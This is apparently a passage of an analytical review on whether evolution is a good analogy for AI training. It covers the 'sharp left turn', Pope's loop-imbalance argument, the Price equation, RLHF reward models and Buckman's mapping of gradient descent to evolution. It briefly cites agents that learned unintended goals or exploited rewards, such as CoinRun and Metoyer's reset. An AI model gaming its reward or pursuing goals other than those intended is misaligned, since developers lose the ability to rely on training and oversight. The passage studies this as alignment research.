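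In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes (2025) replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev. She writes a learning algorithm for early humans, gives them drives such as hunger and pain, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, and then leaves. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Metoyer's experiment has the same structure on a tiny scale. A search chose a reward, Metoyer froze it, and the agents then got a new option. Unlike Byrnes's people, the agents in these experiments could not create new options themselves. Byrnes considers supervision of AI during operation a major difference from Ev's case, but he doubts that people will keep up with systems that go on discovering things, and he does not conclude that AI is safe.

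#### Inner learners that lose what they learn

Pope argues against the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its training as human abilities outran evolution. He attributes the human case to an imbalance between the two loops. At two updates a second for 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while evolution makes one. Almost all of that learning was lost when the animal died, until culture let people pass some of it on. He estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

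The Price equation gives a simple version of this argument. Suppose training adds 1,000 points per generation in the example with two workers, and selection still adds 1. Baldwinian inheritance raises the average starting score by 1 per generation, and Lamarckian inheritance raises it by 1,001. The sudden speedup comes from keeping training gains that used to be discarded. Pope argues that AI training discards too little for a similar speedup. Developers waste little compute on outer searches, he says, and although they train each new model from scratch, each leading model uses far more compute than the one before. Even reusing all the earlier compute would therefore bring a much smaller jump than culture did.

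Pope also doubts that any practical method could give one loop several orders of magnitude more resources than the other, and cites architecture search as evidence. The cases don't support this as stated. The AmoebaNet search trained each candidate on more than a million images, counting repeats, before comparing its accuracy with others, and then discarded the weights. Population-based training ran 2,000 gradient steps between rounds in its translation experiment. Both gaps are far smaller than a factor of a billion, though, and population-based training keeps the weights. His stronger point is that developers get more from one large training run than from splitting the same compute among many small ones.

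His separate point about goals is that modern behavior results from a new training run, because each person learns from birth in the environment they live in, rather than training in the ancestral environment and then moving to the modern one. The AmoebaNet designs are similar in this respect, because each network trained from scratch on its own data. The reset test was also a new training run, since Metoyer trained fresh agents with the reset available. It therefore shows an inherited reward failing in a new environment, whereas CoinRun shows a trained agent failing when its surroundings change.

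#### Direct training and chosen rewards

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares on the blog of the AI company Mechanize, most clearly distinguish training a network directly from training an algorithm that then trains a network. They argue that it is unsurprising if the outer objective fails to predict what the network learns in the second case, but that this is little evidence about the first. Nearly all the evolutionary cases are of the second kind, so they cannot settle what direct training does. CoinRun is evidence against the reply, since its agent trained directly on the intended reward and still learned something else. McAleese notes that this may be easy to fix by placing the coin at random during training.

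McAleese nevertheless finds the evolutionary analogy relevant because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. Developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot on that model's rewards. The order resembles evolution fixing a drive before a lifetime of learning, but developers train the reward model to match human choices rather than selecting it by how well the resulting chatbot behaves. An outer loop like the one in Capture the Flag would train many chatbots on different reward models and keep the reward models whose chatbots did best. Developers do something similar by hand when they compare finished chatbots and revise the reward.

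People also choose what to reward, unlike in natural selection. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training to dog breeding, which has made most breeds friendly to people. All eight searches in the table resemble breeding in this sense. But breeders can select only for what they measure, and several of these searches produced high scores in ways their designers had not wanted.

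Pope makes a related objection in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, arguing that evolution could not select against a taste for ice cream because ice cream did not exist, while developers can penalize behavior they dislike. The argument holds for behavior that appears in training, but developers can include a failure such as Metoyer's reset in training only if someone thinks of it first.

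#### Which loop corresponds to evolution

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, reverses the mapping that Byrnes and Pope prefer. Gradient descent corresponds to evolution, and what a language model picks up from the text in front of it corresponds to learning. Buckman adds that, under some assumptions, evolution becomes gradient descent. This follows from the selection term of the Price equation. If the candidates differ only slightly, fitness is roughly linear in their traits, $w\approx\bar w+\nabla w\cdot(z-\bar z)$, and the term becomes

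$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}\approx\frac{1}{\bar w}\,G\,\nabla w$$

where $G$ is the covariance matrix of the traits. If every trait varies independently with variance $\sigma^2$, selection moves the average candidate along the gradient of fitness with a step size of $\sigma^2/\bar w$. Evolution needs many candidates to estimate that gradient, while gradient descent calculates it directly.

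The formula shows that the two kinds of update are alike, but they act on different things. Natural selection changes a genome that holds far less information than the brain it helps build. Gradient descent changes every weight that produces the model's behavior, which is why Barnett and colleagues compare it to learning in the brain. However, if learning from text is the inner loop, current language models have a clearer second level than critics of the analogy acknowledge. A model that works something out in one conversation normally starts the next with its weights unchanged, so under Buckman's mapping it resembles a Baldwinian learner, whose offspring don't inherit what it learned.
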